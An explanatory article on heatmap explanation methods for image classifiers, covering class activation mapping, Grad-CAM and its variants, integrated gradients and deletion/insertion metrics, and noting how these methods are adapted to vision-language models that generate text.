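# Class activation maps and optimised masks such as iGOS++: from explaining image classifiers to explaining generated text

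## Heatmaps, image classifiers and models that write about images

In computer vision, a heatmap gives each region of an image a number for its importance to a chosen output of a model. Drawn in colour over the image, it shows which parts a method has identified as important, though these may not be the parts that mattered most. Engineers use heatmaps to look for faults in image classifiers, such as a medical model's reliance on something other than the patient's body. Class activation mapping, which dates from 2015, produces a heatmap by adding up signals from inside the network. Mask optimisation, of which iGOS++ (2021) is one form, searches for a small part of the image whose removal eliminates the output.

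Both techniques were developed for image classifiers, which give one score per category. Since 2024 researchers have adapted them to vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and text as input and write text. The adapted versions, LLaVA-CAM and a modified iGOS++, are now baselines for newer methods. Whether a heatmap still means the same thing when the output is a sentence depends on what each kind of model computes.

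### What a classifier computes

An image classifier takes in a picture and puts out one number for every category on a fixed list. This number is the class score, written $S_c$ for category $c$. A last step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k)}$$

A heatmap explains one such number, the target score, and it can change depending on whether that number is a raw score or a probability. Suppose a classifier with two categories gives "dog" a score of 3 and "ball" a score of 1. The probability of "dog" is then 0.88. If the score for "ball" falls to 0, the probability of "dog" rises to 0.95, even though the score for "dog" is still 3. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the raw score for this reason.

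These methods were first developed for classifiers that were convolutional networks. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responded at each position. Later layers apply their own filters to the maps from the layer before. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a network whose first layer runs 96 filters over an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, helps shrink the maps to 55 by 55. The last convolutional layer ends with 256 maps of 6 by 6 cells, so when a map is stretched to the size of the image, each cell covers a block about 37 pixels wide.

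The upper maps are coarse, but they represent more meaningful patterns. Filters in the second layer of that network respond to corners and colour edges, while filters in the fifth respond to dogs, keyboards or, in one case, the grass behind the main object. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) therefore treats a feature map as a map of where some visual pattern is present.

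The other ingredient is the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if each input changed by a tiny amount. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, $S_c = w \cdot I + b$. The weights are then the gradient, and changing a pixel with a weight of 5 moves the score five times as far as the same change to a pixel with a weight of 1. A deep network is very different from a weighted sum overall, but a weighted sum approximates it close to any given image, and a single backward pass yields the weights. Simonyan and colleagues plotted the size of these weights pixel by pixel to make a heatmap. Such maps tend to be noisy, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). They also hold only for small changes. The gradient gives the effect of making a dog's ear slightly darker, which may be a poor guide to the effect of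 removing the ear.

### Reading the network or changing the picture

*COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) sorts most heatmap methods by whether they use gradients and activations inside the network, changes to the input, or some combination.

Activation-based methods take a layer's feature maps, weight each map by its relevance to the class, and add them up. Class activation mapping uses weights the network has already learned, while Grad-CAM derives them from gradients. Both need only one or two passes through the network, so they take little compute. However, the heatmap can be no finer than the layer it comes from, which had between 7 by 7 and 14 by 14 cells in the networks Zhou and colleagues used.

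The weights matter because a strong response inside the network may have little influence on the output. For one photograph of a car, Zeiler and Fergus found that the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to the text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

They found this out more directly, by sliding a grey square across the image and recording the probability of the correct class at every position. With a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if a ball in the picture stayed visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes a similar experiment, in which the map stores the original class score minus the score after masking for each position of the square. The experimenter's choice of square size affects how sharp or smooth the map is, and of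 the sizes from 10 to 90 pixels, 35 by 35 gave a good compromise.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses thousands of random masks instead of a single square (8,000 for one network). It runs the classifier on each masked image, then averages the masks, weighting each by the score its masked image received. Regions that tend to be visible when the score is high therefore get high values. iGOS++ replaces the random sampling with optimisation. It uses gradients to adjust two masks, which are grids of values from 0 to 1 that set how much of each region to keep. One mask is for removing regions and the other is for restoring them, and the method multiplies them to get the heatmap.

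All these methods have to fill the removed region with something, such as grey, black, noise or a blurred copy of the picture. The image that supplies the filling is called the reference image. The main advantage of changing the picture is that it tests influence directly, but it usually takes many runs of the model. A photograph with a grey hole is also unlike the photographs the model trained on, so some of the drop in score may come from the hole itself rather than from the loss of what it covers.

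### How a vision-language model writes an answer

A VLM joins an image encoder to a language model. The encoder is often a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. An image of $H$ by $W$ pixels with patches of side $P$ gives $HW/P^2$ vectors. For example, the small transformer trained in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) cuts an image of 64 by 64 pixels into patches of 4 by 4, which gives 256 vectors. A connector then converts the encoder's vectors into visual tokens, which the language model takes as input along with the question's text tokens (words or pieces of words).

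Each visual token stands for one patch of the image, but every layer of a vision transformer mixes information between patches, so by the end the vector for a patch of sky may carry information about the bird next to it. The correspondence between tokens and patches is even looser in VLMs that run several encoders side by side or take in the image at several resolutions. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) consider matching internal features to places in the image unreliable in such models.

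The language model writes its answer autoregressively, that is, one token at a time, with each new token depending on those before it. At step $t$ it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws the next one:

$$a_t \sim P(a_t \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1};\, I, Q)$$

where $I$ is the image, $Q$ the question and $a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}$ the answer so far. Then it adds $a_t$ to the input and repeats the step.

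This procedure has no equivalent of a class score. A sentence of a dozen tokens has a dozen probabilities, and many of them have little to do with the picture. Xing and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM, who had painted a certain picture. It replied, "Yes, the painting was created by Leonardo da Vinci." They then blurred the image completely and measured the probability of each token in the same reply. The words "painting", "was" and "by" kept almost the same probabilities as before, because grammar and context are enough to predict them. So did "ardo", "da" and "inci", because the first piece of the name is enough to predict the rest. The model's tendency to predict a token from the text alone is called the language prior. Since the image has so little effect on the probability of "inci", a heatmap for that token would explain almost nothing.

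When the model wrote freely about the blurred image, it now named Vincent van Gogh. This answer differs from the original in wording and structure, so the two can't be compared token by token. A method that let the model write a new answer for every altered image would soon produce hundreds of different sentences. Fixed-answer scoring avoids this problem by reusing the original answer. The experimenter changes the image, gives the model the question and that answer, and records the probability of each token in the answer. Because the whole answer is already there, a single forward pass gives all the probabilities.

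The idea predates today's VLMs. In 2018, Petsiuk and colleagues applied it to a captioning model, holding the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street" fixed while they masked the image, and drew separate maps for "horse" and "carriage". The sentence doesn't have to come from the model, and they also drew a map for the arbitrary word "white". Fixed-answer scoring measures something a little narrower than it sounds, because the model receives all the earlier words of the answer, including any that it would no longer have written. Those words can keep the probability of later words high even when the image is masked. The procedure also produces a row of numbers, and somebody has to decide which of them to combine into a target score.

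### Deletion and insertion scores

Given a target score, one can test a heatmap by removing or restoring the pixels it marks as important. The usual tests, the deletion and insertion scores, come from Petsiuk and colleagues. For the deletion score, one removes pixels from the image, starting with those the heatmap ranks most important, and records the model's confidence after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve. Lower is better, because confidence drops early if the heatmap has found the right pixels. For the insertion score, one starts from the reference image and restores pixels in the same order. A good heatmap then makes confidence rise early, so higher is better.

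Suppose the confidence is 0 on the reference image, 0.6 with 25% of the image restored, 0.9 with 50%, 0.95 with 75% and 1.0 on the full image. Joining the points with straight lines gives four strips, each 0.25 wide, and the height of each strip is the average of its two ends:

$$0.25 \times (0.3 + 0.75 + 0.925 + 0.975) \approx 0.74$$

Suppose also that deletion lowers the confidence from 1.0 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and then 0. The same sum gives a deletion score of 0.30.

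A score of 0.74 can't be judged good or bad on its own. If a heatmap ranks the pixels at random, a random three quarters of the image is visible both when deletion has removed a quarter and when insertion has restored three quarters. The model's average confidence must then be the same in both cases, and likewise for every other fraction, so a random ranking has equal deletion and insertion scores on average, provided both tests use the same reference image. The size of that shared score depends on the model and on what fills the missing pixels. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared two classifiers with the same architecture but different training. One of them still predicted the right class with confidence when most of the image was missing. For a model like that, any order of pixels gives high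 insertion and deletion scores.

Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score removes this common level. The difference is zero on average for a random ranking, and 0.44 in the example above. Blücher and colleagues ranked the same handful of heatmap methods under 40 set-ups, varying the filling, the number of pieces and the classifier. They measured insertion by removing the least important pieces first, which traces the insertion curve backwards. Deletion alone gave 17 different orderings of the methods and insertion alone gave 23. The difference between the two scores gave 7, which disagreed only about neighbouring and low-ranked methods.

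Jia and colleagues tested a random ranking of pixels on 198 maps of defects in semiconductor wafers. For their small vision transformer, the random ranking scored 0.480 on both deletion and insertion, while a heatmap built from the model's attention weights scored 0.221 on deletion and 0.689 on insertion, a gap of 0.47. For one of their convolutional networks, Grad-CAM scored 0.544 on deletion and 0.501 on insertion. That gap is slightly negative, so the heatmap ordered the pixels no better than chance for that classifier, although the insertion score alone looks respectable.

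Published deletion and insertion scores need careful interpretation because the original recipe of Petsiuk and colleagues fills with a constant colour for deletion but starts from a blurred image for insertion. They chose the blur partly because it gave every method a higher insertion score. Even a random ranking can therefore show a gap between the two scores, so a fair comparison is with the scores of a random ranking.

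The tests also apply to written answers, with a score from fixed-answer scoring replacing the class probability. The language prior keeps many tokens probable even when the image is blank, so Xing and colleagues rescale the results using the scores for the original image and the reference image.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Deletion and insertion scores are meant to measure faithfulness, which is how well a heatmap reflects what the model used. Plausibility is how well the heatmap matches what a person would point to. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two, and that asking people whether an explanation looks right can measure only plausibility. If people could tell by looking how the model had reached its output, they would not need the explanation. The same objection applies to scoring a heatmap against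 outlines that people have drawn around objects. As Petsiuk and colleagues point out, a classifier may detect cows by the grass they stand on, in which case a heatmap that highlights the grass is faithful but scores poorly against an outline of the cow.

*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Li, 2021) describes how researchers at Oregon State University applied iGOS++ to a network that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted characters printed in the corner of the image, where no doctor would have pointed. These implausible heatmaps were useful because they revealed that the network could rely on the characters. It still reported COVID-19 when the researchers blurred the chest and left the character sharp, and removing such characters from the data made later classifiers generalise better.

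The opposite error is probably more common and certainly harder to notice. Li reports that in many of the group's user studies, simple heatmaps raised people's trust in a network without helping them predict what it would do, and sometimes made their predictions worse. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than reject every method that fails somewhere. Any explanation simplifies, they argue, and some input will always expose the simplification.

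Judging a VLM's heatmap by eye is unreliable, but very tempting because the reader can infer from the answer where the heatmap should be. Xing and colleagues show LLaVA-1.5 answering a counting question correctly while the heatmap highlights an irrelevant part of the picture. A person looking at the picture cannot tell whether the model got the number from the wrong evidence or from the language prior, or whether the heatmap is wrong.

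## Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping divides a class score among the locations in an image. The values in a network's last feature maps still correspond to locations, but in most networks several layers of computation separate these maps from the score, so the score cannot be divided exactly. Zhou and colleagues used networks with almost no computation between the two. Grad-CAM extends their method to other networks but is less exact.

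### Dividing the score among places

The networks in question end in two simple steps. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$ in the last convolutional layer, and $Z$ for the number of cells in a map. The first step, global average pooling, replaces each map by its mean:

$$F_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

The second step is a single linear layer. It multiplies each mean by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

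$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k F_k$$

The weight $w^c_k$ is positive if pattern $k$ counts as evidence for category $c$ and negative if it counts against it. (Zhou and colleagues leave out the usual constant term, which made little difference to accuracy.) Both steps are sums, so one can add over the maps first and over the places second:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

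The grid $M_c$ is the class activation map, and its mean is the class score. Zhou and colleagues write $F_k$ as a sum instead of a mean, which only changes the scale of the weights.

Suppose the last layer has just two maps of 2 by 2 cells, with weights 0.5 and −0.25:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The means are 1 and 0.5, so the score is $0.5 \times 1 - 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.375$. The class activation map is

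$$M_c = 0.5\,A^1 - 0.25\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its mean is $(2 - 0.5)/4 = 0.375$, the same number. The top-left cell added 0.5 to the score and the bottom-right cell took away 0.125. To get a heatmap, one stretches this grid to the size of the image.

Each category has its own weights, so the same photograph produces a different map for each category. In a picture of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, while the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

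The main drawback is that the network has to end in average pooling and one linear layer. Zhou and colleagues replaced the final layers of three well-known classifiers with these and trained the modified networks further on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. This lowered accuracy. The share of images whose top prediction was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet and from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet. For AlexNet it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two convolutional layers brought it down to 44.9%.

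In return, the networks could locate objects after training only on category labels. Zhou and colleagues kept the cells above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. On the test set, with some hand-made rules for choosing boxes, the modified GoogLeNet failed to name and locate the object within five guesses on 37.1% of images. An AlexNet trained on human-drawn boxes failed on 34.2%, and a GoogLeNet trained on such boxes on 26.7%. This was impressive in 2015, but locating the object only tests whether a map is plausible. The evidence that these maps are faithful comes from the algebra above.

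### From learned weights to gradients

In a network with a more complicated ending, no single learned weight connects a feature map to a category. Grad-CAM uses the gradient instead. One runs the image through the network, picks a category, and sends a backward pass from its raw score down to the chosen feature maps. This gives a gradient for every cell of every map. The weight of a map is the average of its gradients:

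$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps, with negative values set to zero by a function called ReLU:

$$L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

For a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer, Grad-CAM reduces to the original class activation mapping. The score is $\sum_k w^c_k \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$, so the gradient is $w^c_k / Z$ in every cell, and the average gradient is the same. Before ReLU removes the negative values, Grad-CAM's map is therefore $M_c / Z$. Rescaling the heatmap to run from 0 to 1 for display removes the factor $1/Z$. In the example, the gradients are 0.125 throughout the first map and −0.0625 throughout the second, which gives 0.5 at top left and −0.125 at bottom right. ReLU then changes the −0.125 to 0.

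*Grad-CAM* removes negative cells on the grounds that they are likely to belong to other categories in the picture. Leaving them in raised the localisation error on ImageNet from 59.7% to 75.0%. But after the removal, the values in the example add up to 0.5, while the score is 0.375, and a viewer can't distinguish a region that counted against the category from one that had no effect. A second map, made with the signs of the gradients reversed, shows which regions counted against the category. In the example, it would highlight the bottom-right cell.

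Grad-CAM doesn't change the network, so the classifier keeps its accuracy. On VGG-16, a 16-layer version of VGGnet, it located objects about as well as class activation mapping did on the retrained version. Grad-CAM's localisation error was 56.5% for the first guess and 46.4% within five guesses, compared with 57.2% and 45.1% for class activation mapping.

Grad-CAM also proved useful for finding faults in classifiers. The Grad-CAM paper describes a classifier trained on pictures from an image search engine to tell doctors from nurses. It reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set, and the heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Adding female doctors and male nurses, while keeping the number of pictures per category the same, raised accuracy to 90%. This improvement is better evidence for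 the diagnosis than the heatmaps alone, because it shows that the gender imbalance affected the classifier.

### One weight for a whole map

Averaging the gradients is harmless when every cell of a feature map has the same gradient. When the gradients differ, averaging can make Grad-CAM highlight areas that did not affect the score (Draelos and Carin, 2020, *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*).

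Suppose a network has one 2 by 2 feature map, no pooling, and a separate weight for each cell: 1 for the top-left cell and 0 for the other three. If the map contains a 4 at top left and a 2 at bottom right, the score is 4, all of it from the top-left cell. The gradients are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Grad-CAM multiplies the map by their average, 0.25, so its heatmap has 1 at top left and 0.5 at bottom right. The bottom-right cell appears half as important as the top-left cell, even though changing it would not affect the score.

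HiResCAM, the alternative that Draelos and Carin propose, multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the maps:

$$L_c(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

This gives 4 and 0 in the example. For any network that ends in one linear layer, with or without pooling, the cells of this map add up to the score minus its constant term. Draelos and Carin found that Grad-CAM's heatmaps were often larger and rounder than HiResCAM's, and sometimes highlighted a different object.

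Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that cannot use the bottom of the image, so the correct explanation for that part is known. They trained a variant of VGG-16 with all the weights connecting the bottom nine of the 14 rows in its last feature maps to the rest of the network fixed at zero. This prevents the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows from influencing the output. The classifier still worked well, with the right category among its top five predictions for 87.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 90.4% for an unrestricted version.

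They then made two sets of 100 pictures, each with one animal in the upper part and another of the same species in the dead strip. Their measure of misplaced heat is 0 if none of the heat lies in the strip and 100 if all of it does. Grad-CAM scored about 22 on both sets. Six related methods scored between 18 and 56, and HiResCAM scored 0.

HiResCAM's heatmaps had the opposite error, as they were blank over the bottom 61% of the image although the dead strip covers only 24%. Each cell of a feature map depends on a much wider area of the image than the block it covers in the heatmap, so the pixels just above the strip did affect the score, through cells higher up. The guarantee for HiResCAM therefore holds for cells of the last layer, but only roughly for pixels.

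Whether this objection applies depends on the network and the layer. ResNet-50, a common choice in later experiments, ends in average pooling and one linear layer, so class activation mapping, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same heatmap at its last convolutional layer, and the objection doesn't apply there. It does apply to networks like VGG-16, to earlier layers of any network, and to models with a lot of computation after the feature maps.

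### Small and repeated objects

Averaging also favours patterns that cover a large area. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with three feature maps of 80 cells each, which detect different objects or parts of objects. The patterns cover 15, 4 and 2 cells, and the gradient is 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest object nearly vanishes from the heatmap, even though the gradient in its cells is just as large. If a photograph contains several dogs that activate different maps, some of the dogs may fade from the heatmap.

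Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

$$w^c_k = \sum_{i,j} a^{kc}_{ij}\, \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial Y_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right), \qquad a^{kc}_{ij} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y_c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 Y_c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} + \sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}\, \dfrac{\partial^3 Y_c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}}$$

The formula needs only one backward pass. Chattopadhyay and colleagues set $Y_c = \exp(S_c)$, and if the later layers are linear or ReLU, the second and third derivatives are powers of the first. Writing $g$ for $\partial S_c / \partial A^k_{ij}$, the fraction becomes $1/(2 + g\sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab})$ wherever $g$ is not zero. For a positive gradient, the fraction shrinks as the map's total activation grows, which reduces the influence of patterns that cover a large area.

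In the first worked example, the coefficient for $A^1$ is $1/(2 + 0.125 \times 4) = 0.4$. The weight of $A^2$ is zero because its gradients are negative, so $A^2$ has no effect in Grad-CAM++. This is a second difference from Grad-CAM, where a map with a negative weight can cancel heat in cells it shares with other maps.

In *Smooth Grad-CAM++*, Omeiza, Speakman and colleagues (2019) tried to make these heatmaps sharper. They added random noise to several copies of the image (five in their illustrations), averaged the derivatives over the copies, and used the averages in the Grad-CAM++ weights. Their printed formula also has the first derivative in the numerator where Grad-CAM++ has the second, so the method may do more than add smoothing. The evidence for the method is thin because they judged the results by eye on a few images.

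### Gradients and removal

Grad-CAM can miss a feature that the score depends on, because a gradient measures only the effect of small changes. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as a feature's activation increases, then stays flat. If the activation is well past the point where the score levels off, the gradient is 0 and Grad-CAM gives the feature a weight of 0, even though removing the feature would lower the score from 1 to 0.

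Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, found a similar mismatch in a real network. They took three feature maps that Grad-CAM had weighted 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021, and used each as a mask that kept only the highlighted part of the picture. The map with the highest weight produced the smallest increase in the score.

Score-CAM turns this test into a method. It stretches each feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the image by it. Then it runs the classifier on the masked image and subtracts the score for a reference image. A softmax over these differences gives the weights:

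$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{\exp(C_k)}{\sum_m \exp(C_m)}, \qquad C_k = f_c(X \circ H^k) - f_c(X_b)$$

Here $X$ is the image, $H^k$ the rescaled map, $X_b$ the reference image and $f_c$ the classifier's output for category $c$, which can be a raw score or a probability. Wang and colleagues found that this choice affects what the map highlights. In a picture of a dog and a cat, weights based on raw scores for "tiger cat" highlighted both animals, while weights based on probabilities highlighted only the cat. This is probably because a mask that leaves the dog visible lowers the probability of "tiger cat" even if its raw score stays the same.

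The Score-CAM paper compared methods by keeping the half of each picture that a heatmap ranked highest and measuring how far the classifier's confidence fell. Over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the average drop was 47.8% for Grad-CAM, 45.5% for Grad-CAM++ and 31.5% for Score-CAM. The test somewhat favours Score-CAM, which sets its weights by a very similar procedure. Score-CAM is also much slower than the other two because it runs the classifier once for every feature map, and the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 feature maps.

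Ablation-CAM instead sets each feature map to zero in turn and uses the fraction of the score lost as that map's weight. This again takes one run per map, and it ignores interactions between maps. If two maps carry the same evidence, removing either one alone may change the score little.

Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, deal with the interactions by using SHAP values. The SHAP value of a feature map is the change in score when one adds it to the maps already present, averaged over every order in which one could add them. Computing this exactly is hopeless for hundreds of maps. Their method, LIFT-CAM, approximates it in a single backward pass with DeepLIFT, a technique that compares each activation with a reference value (here zero) and passes the differences back through the network. The weights account for the whole change in score:

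$$\sum_k \alpha^c_k = F_c(A) - F_c(0)$$

where $F_c$ is the part of the network after the feature maps. If that part is linear, as in ResNet-50, the weights equal the exact SHAP values.

The heatmap itself doesn't have this property. In the first worked example, the weights are 0.5 and −0.125, which add up to the score of 0.375. LIFT-CAM then multiplies them by the maps, as all these methods do, and gets 2 at top left and −0.25 at bottom right before it removes negative values. The mean of the heatmap at that stage is 0.4375, not 0.375, because the activations have been counted twice.

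These weights do not necessarily predict how the score changes when part of the image is covered. Even when class activation mapping divides the score exactly among locations, it uses the activations from the intact image, and covering a region also changes the activations around it.

The Grad-CAM work directly compared heat maps with the effect of covering regions only once, and the agreement was weak. Over 2,510 images, the researchers ranked regions by Grad-CAM and by how much the score dropped when a patch covered them. The rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For class activation mapping it was 0.208. The researchers took this as a sign of faithfulness because Grad-CAM did better than the earlier methods they tested, but with a correlation of 0.25, removing a region with high heat could easily have little effect on the score.

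### Resolution and the choice of layer

ResNet-50 turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into final feature maps of 7 by 7 cells. A Grad-CAM heatmap from that layer therefore has only 49 values, each for a block 32 pixels wide. Interpolation smooths the picture and hides how little detail it contains. Finer maps located objects better when Zhou and colleagues removed some of GoogLeNet's last layers to get maps of 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7. The localisation error within five guesses fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, although the shortened network classified images less accurately. Even 14 by 14 cells can be too coarse for thin objects. When *Grad-CAM*'s heatmaps were used as the starting point for outlining objects, the method missed some bicycles.

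One remedy, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies the heatmap by a fine-grained map of pixel gradients, so the result shows a cat's stripes as well as its position. But the fine detail comes from the pixel gradients, which look nearly the same whichever category they are computed for.

The other remedy is to use an earlier layer, whose maps have more cells. However, Grad-CAM's localisation got progressively worse as the researchers moved towards the input, because earlier filters respond to edges and textures that occur all over the picture. Gradients also become less orderly as they pass back through many layers, and *Relevance-CAM* (2021) gives this as the reason for the noisy heatmaps that gradient-based methods produce at intermediate layers. It sets the weights with a different backward rule, layer-wise relevance propagation.

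LayerCAM, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), multiplies each cell of a map by its own gradient instead of using one weight for the whole map. HiResCAM does the same, but LayerCAM first sets negative gradients to zero. The resulting heatmaps are usable at several depths, so Jiang and colleagues combine the rough position from late layers with the fine detail from early ones. Plain Grad-CAM is still usually applied to the last convolutional layer. This convention is based largely on which heatmaps look best and locate objects best, so it favours plausibility.

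### Why Grad-CAM became the usual baseline

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, with no sampled masks, step size or iteration count. It is deterministic, and the researcher chooses only the layer and the target score, so two groups that make the same choices should get the same heatmap for the same network and image. The target can be any score with a gradient, including the log-probability of a caption, which later made Grad-CAM easy to apply to models that generate text.

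Grad-CAM has performed well enough to be a useful baseline. In 2023, Daroya and colleagues tested seven methods on whether their heatmaps stay the same when altering the image doesn't change the prediction, and differ when it does. Grad-CAM had the best combined score, but its heatmaps varied too little on datasets of closely related categories.

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, a more recent comparison of 11 methods, found less even results for Grad-CAM. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score, 0.630, and the worst deletion score, 0.165. Broad, smooth heatmaps could produce this pattern, because following them restores whole objects early in the insertion test but also removes many pixels that matter little early in the deletion test. Grad-CAM's insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.465, second only to the 0.481 of SmoothGrad,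 which averages pixel gradients over noisy copies of the image.

Grad-CAM's rank among the methods changes with the model. Measured by the same difference, it came first on a vision transformer, with 0.387, but eighth on the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, with 0.136. With ResNet-50 on photographs of skin lesions, it scored 0.222 for insertion and 0.351 for deletion. If both tests filled the missing pixels in the same way, these scores are worse than a random ranking of the pixels would get on average.

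## Integrated gradients and the search for a small mask

A gradient can be zero for evidence that the score depends on, so integrated gradients add up the gradients along a path from an empty picture to the full one. Mask optimisation searches for the smallest part of the picture whose removal lowers the score. I-GOS, the predecessor of iGOS++, uses integrated gradients to guide that search.

### Adding up gradients along a path

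Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a reference image with a score close to zero, such as a black one. They fade in the real image in small equal steps, compute the gradient of the score at each step and average the gradients. The value for pixel $i$ is this average times the distance the pixel has moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (I_i - \tilde I_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\tilde I + t\,(I - \tilde I)\big)}{\partial I_i}\, dt$$

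Here $I$ is the image, $\tilde I$ is the reference image, $f$ is the target score, and $t$ runs from 0 at the reference image to 1 at the full image.

In each tiny step, the score changes by the sum of every pixel's gradient times its movement. Adding up the steps gives the whole change in score:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = f(I) - f(\tilde I)$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It holds for almost any network, whereas class activation mapping only divides the score exactly if the network ends in a particular way.

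Completeness also means that integrated gradients still give credit to a feature when the score has levelled off, whereas Grad-CAM can miss it. In the paper's example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the score rises with $x$ until $x = 1$ and is flat beyond, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0. Integrated gradients average the gradient along the path from a reference value of $x = 0$ to $x = 2$. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in score.

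In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral, and each step requires a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the values assigned to the pixels roughly add up to the change in score, and taking more steps if they don't.

Completeness fixes the total but not how to divide it, so every path from the reference image to the image gives values with the right sum, but different paths can give very different heatmaps. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and reference values of 0, the straight path gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input throughout. Averaging over every order of adding the inputs, as SHAP values do, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective. They originally defended the straight path with a uniqueness proof. *Four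 Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and it supplies four repaired versions. Even a sound proof of this kind shows only that the method follows from certain rules for sharing credit.

The attributions also depend on the reference image. If that image is black, a black pixel doesn't change along the path, so its attribution is zero even if it belongs to a black dog that the classifier recognised.

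### Why the heatmaps look diffuse

Heatmaps from integrated gradients tend to be speckled, with high values scattered over the background. Much of this speckle comes from the part of the path where the score has already levelled off. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured this effect on 2,500 ImageNet photographs. For Inception-v3, a convolutional classifier, the score completed 90% of its rise in the first 28% of the path on average. The rest of the path accounted for only a tenth of the rise, but it contributed pixel values about 2.5 times as large as those from the first part.

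This is possible because positive and negative values cancel. If brightening one pixel by one unit adds 3 to the score and brightening its neighbour by the same amount subtracts 3, brightening both leaves the score unchanged, even though the heatmap gives one pixel a 3 and the other a −3.

Miglani and colleagues then compared how well the two parts of the path rank the pixels, using the equivalent of the insertion score minus the deletion score. The result was 0.284 for the part where the score rises, 0.157 for the flat part and 0.249 for the whole path. The speckle therefore makes the heatmap less faithful as well as harder to read.

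*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) adds that the gradients on irrelevant pixels often point in similar directions from one step to the next, so they build up instead of averaging out. Its method takes a different path, changing the pixels with the smallest gradients first. *IDGI* (Yang, Wang and Bilgic, 2023) leaves the path unchanged but keeps only the part of each step that lies along the gradient, which accounts for the whole change in score.

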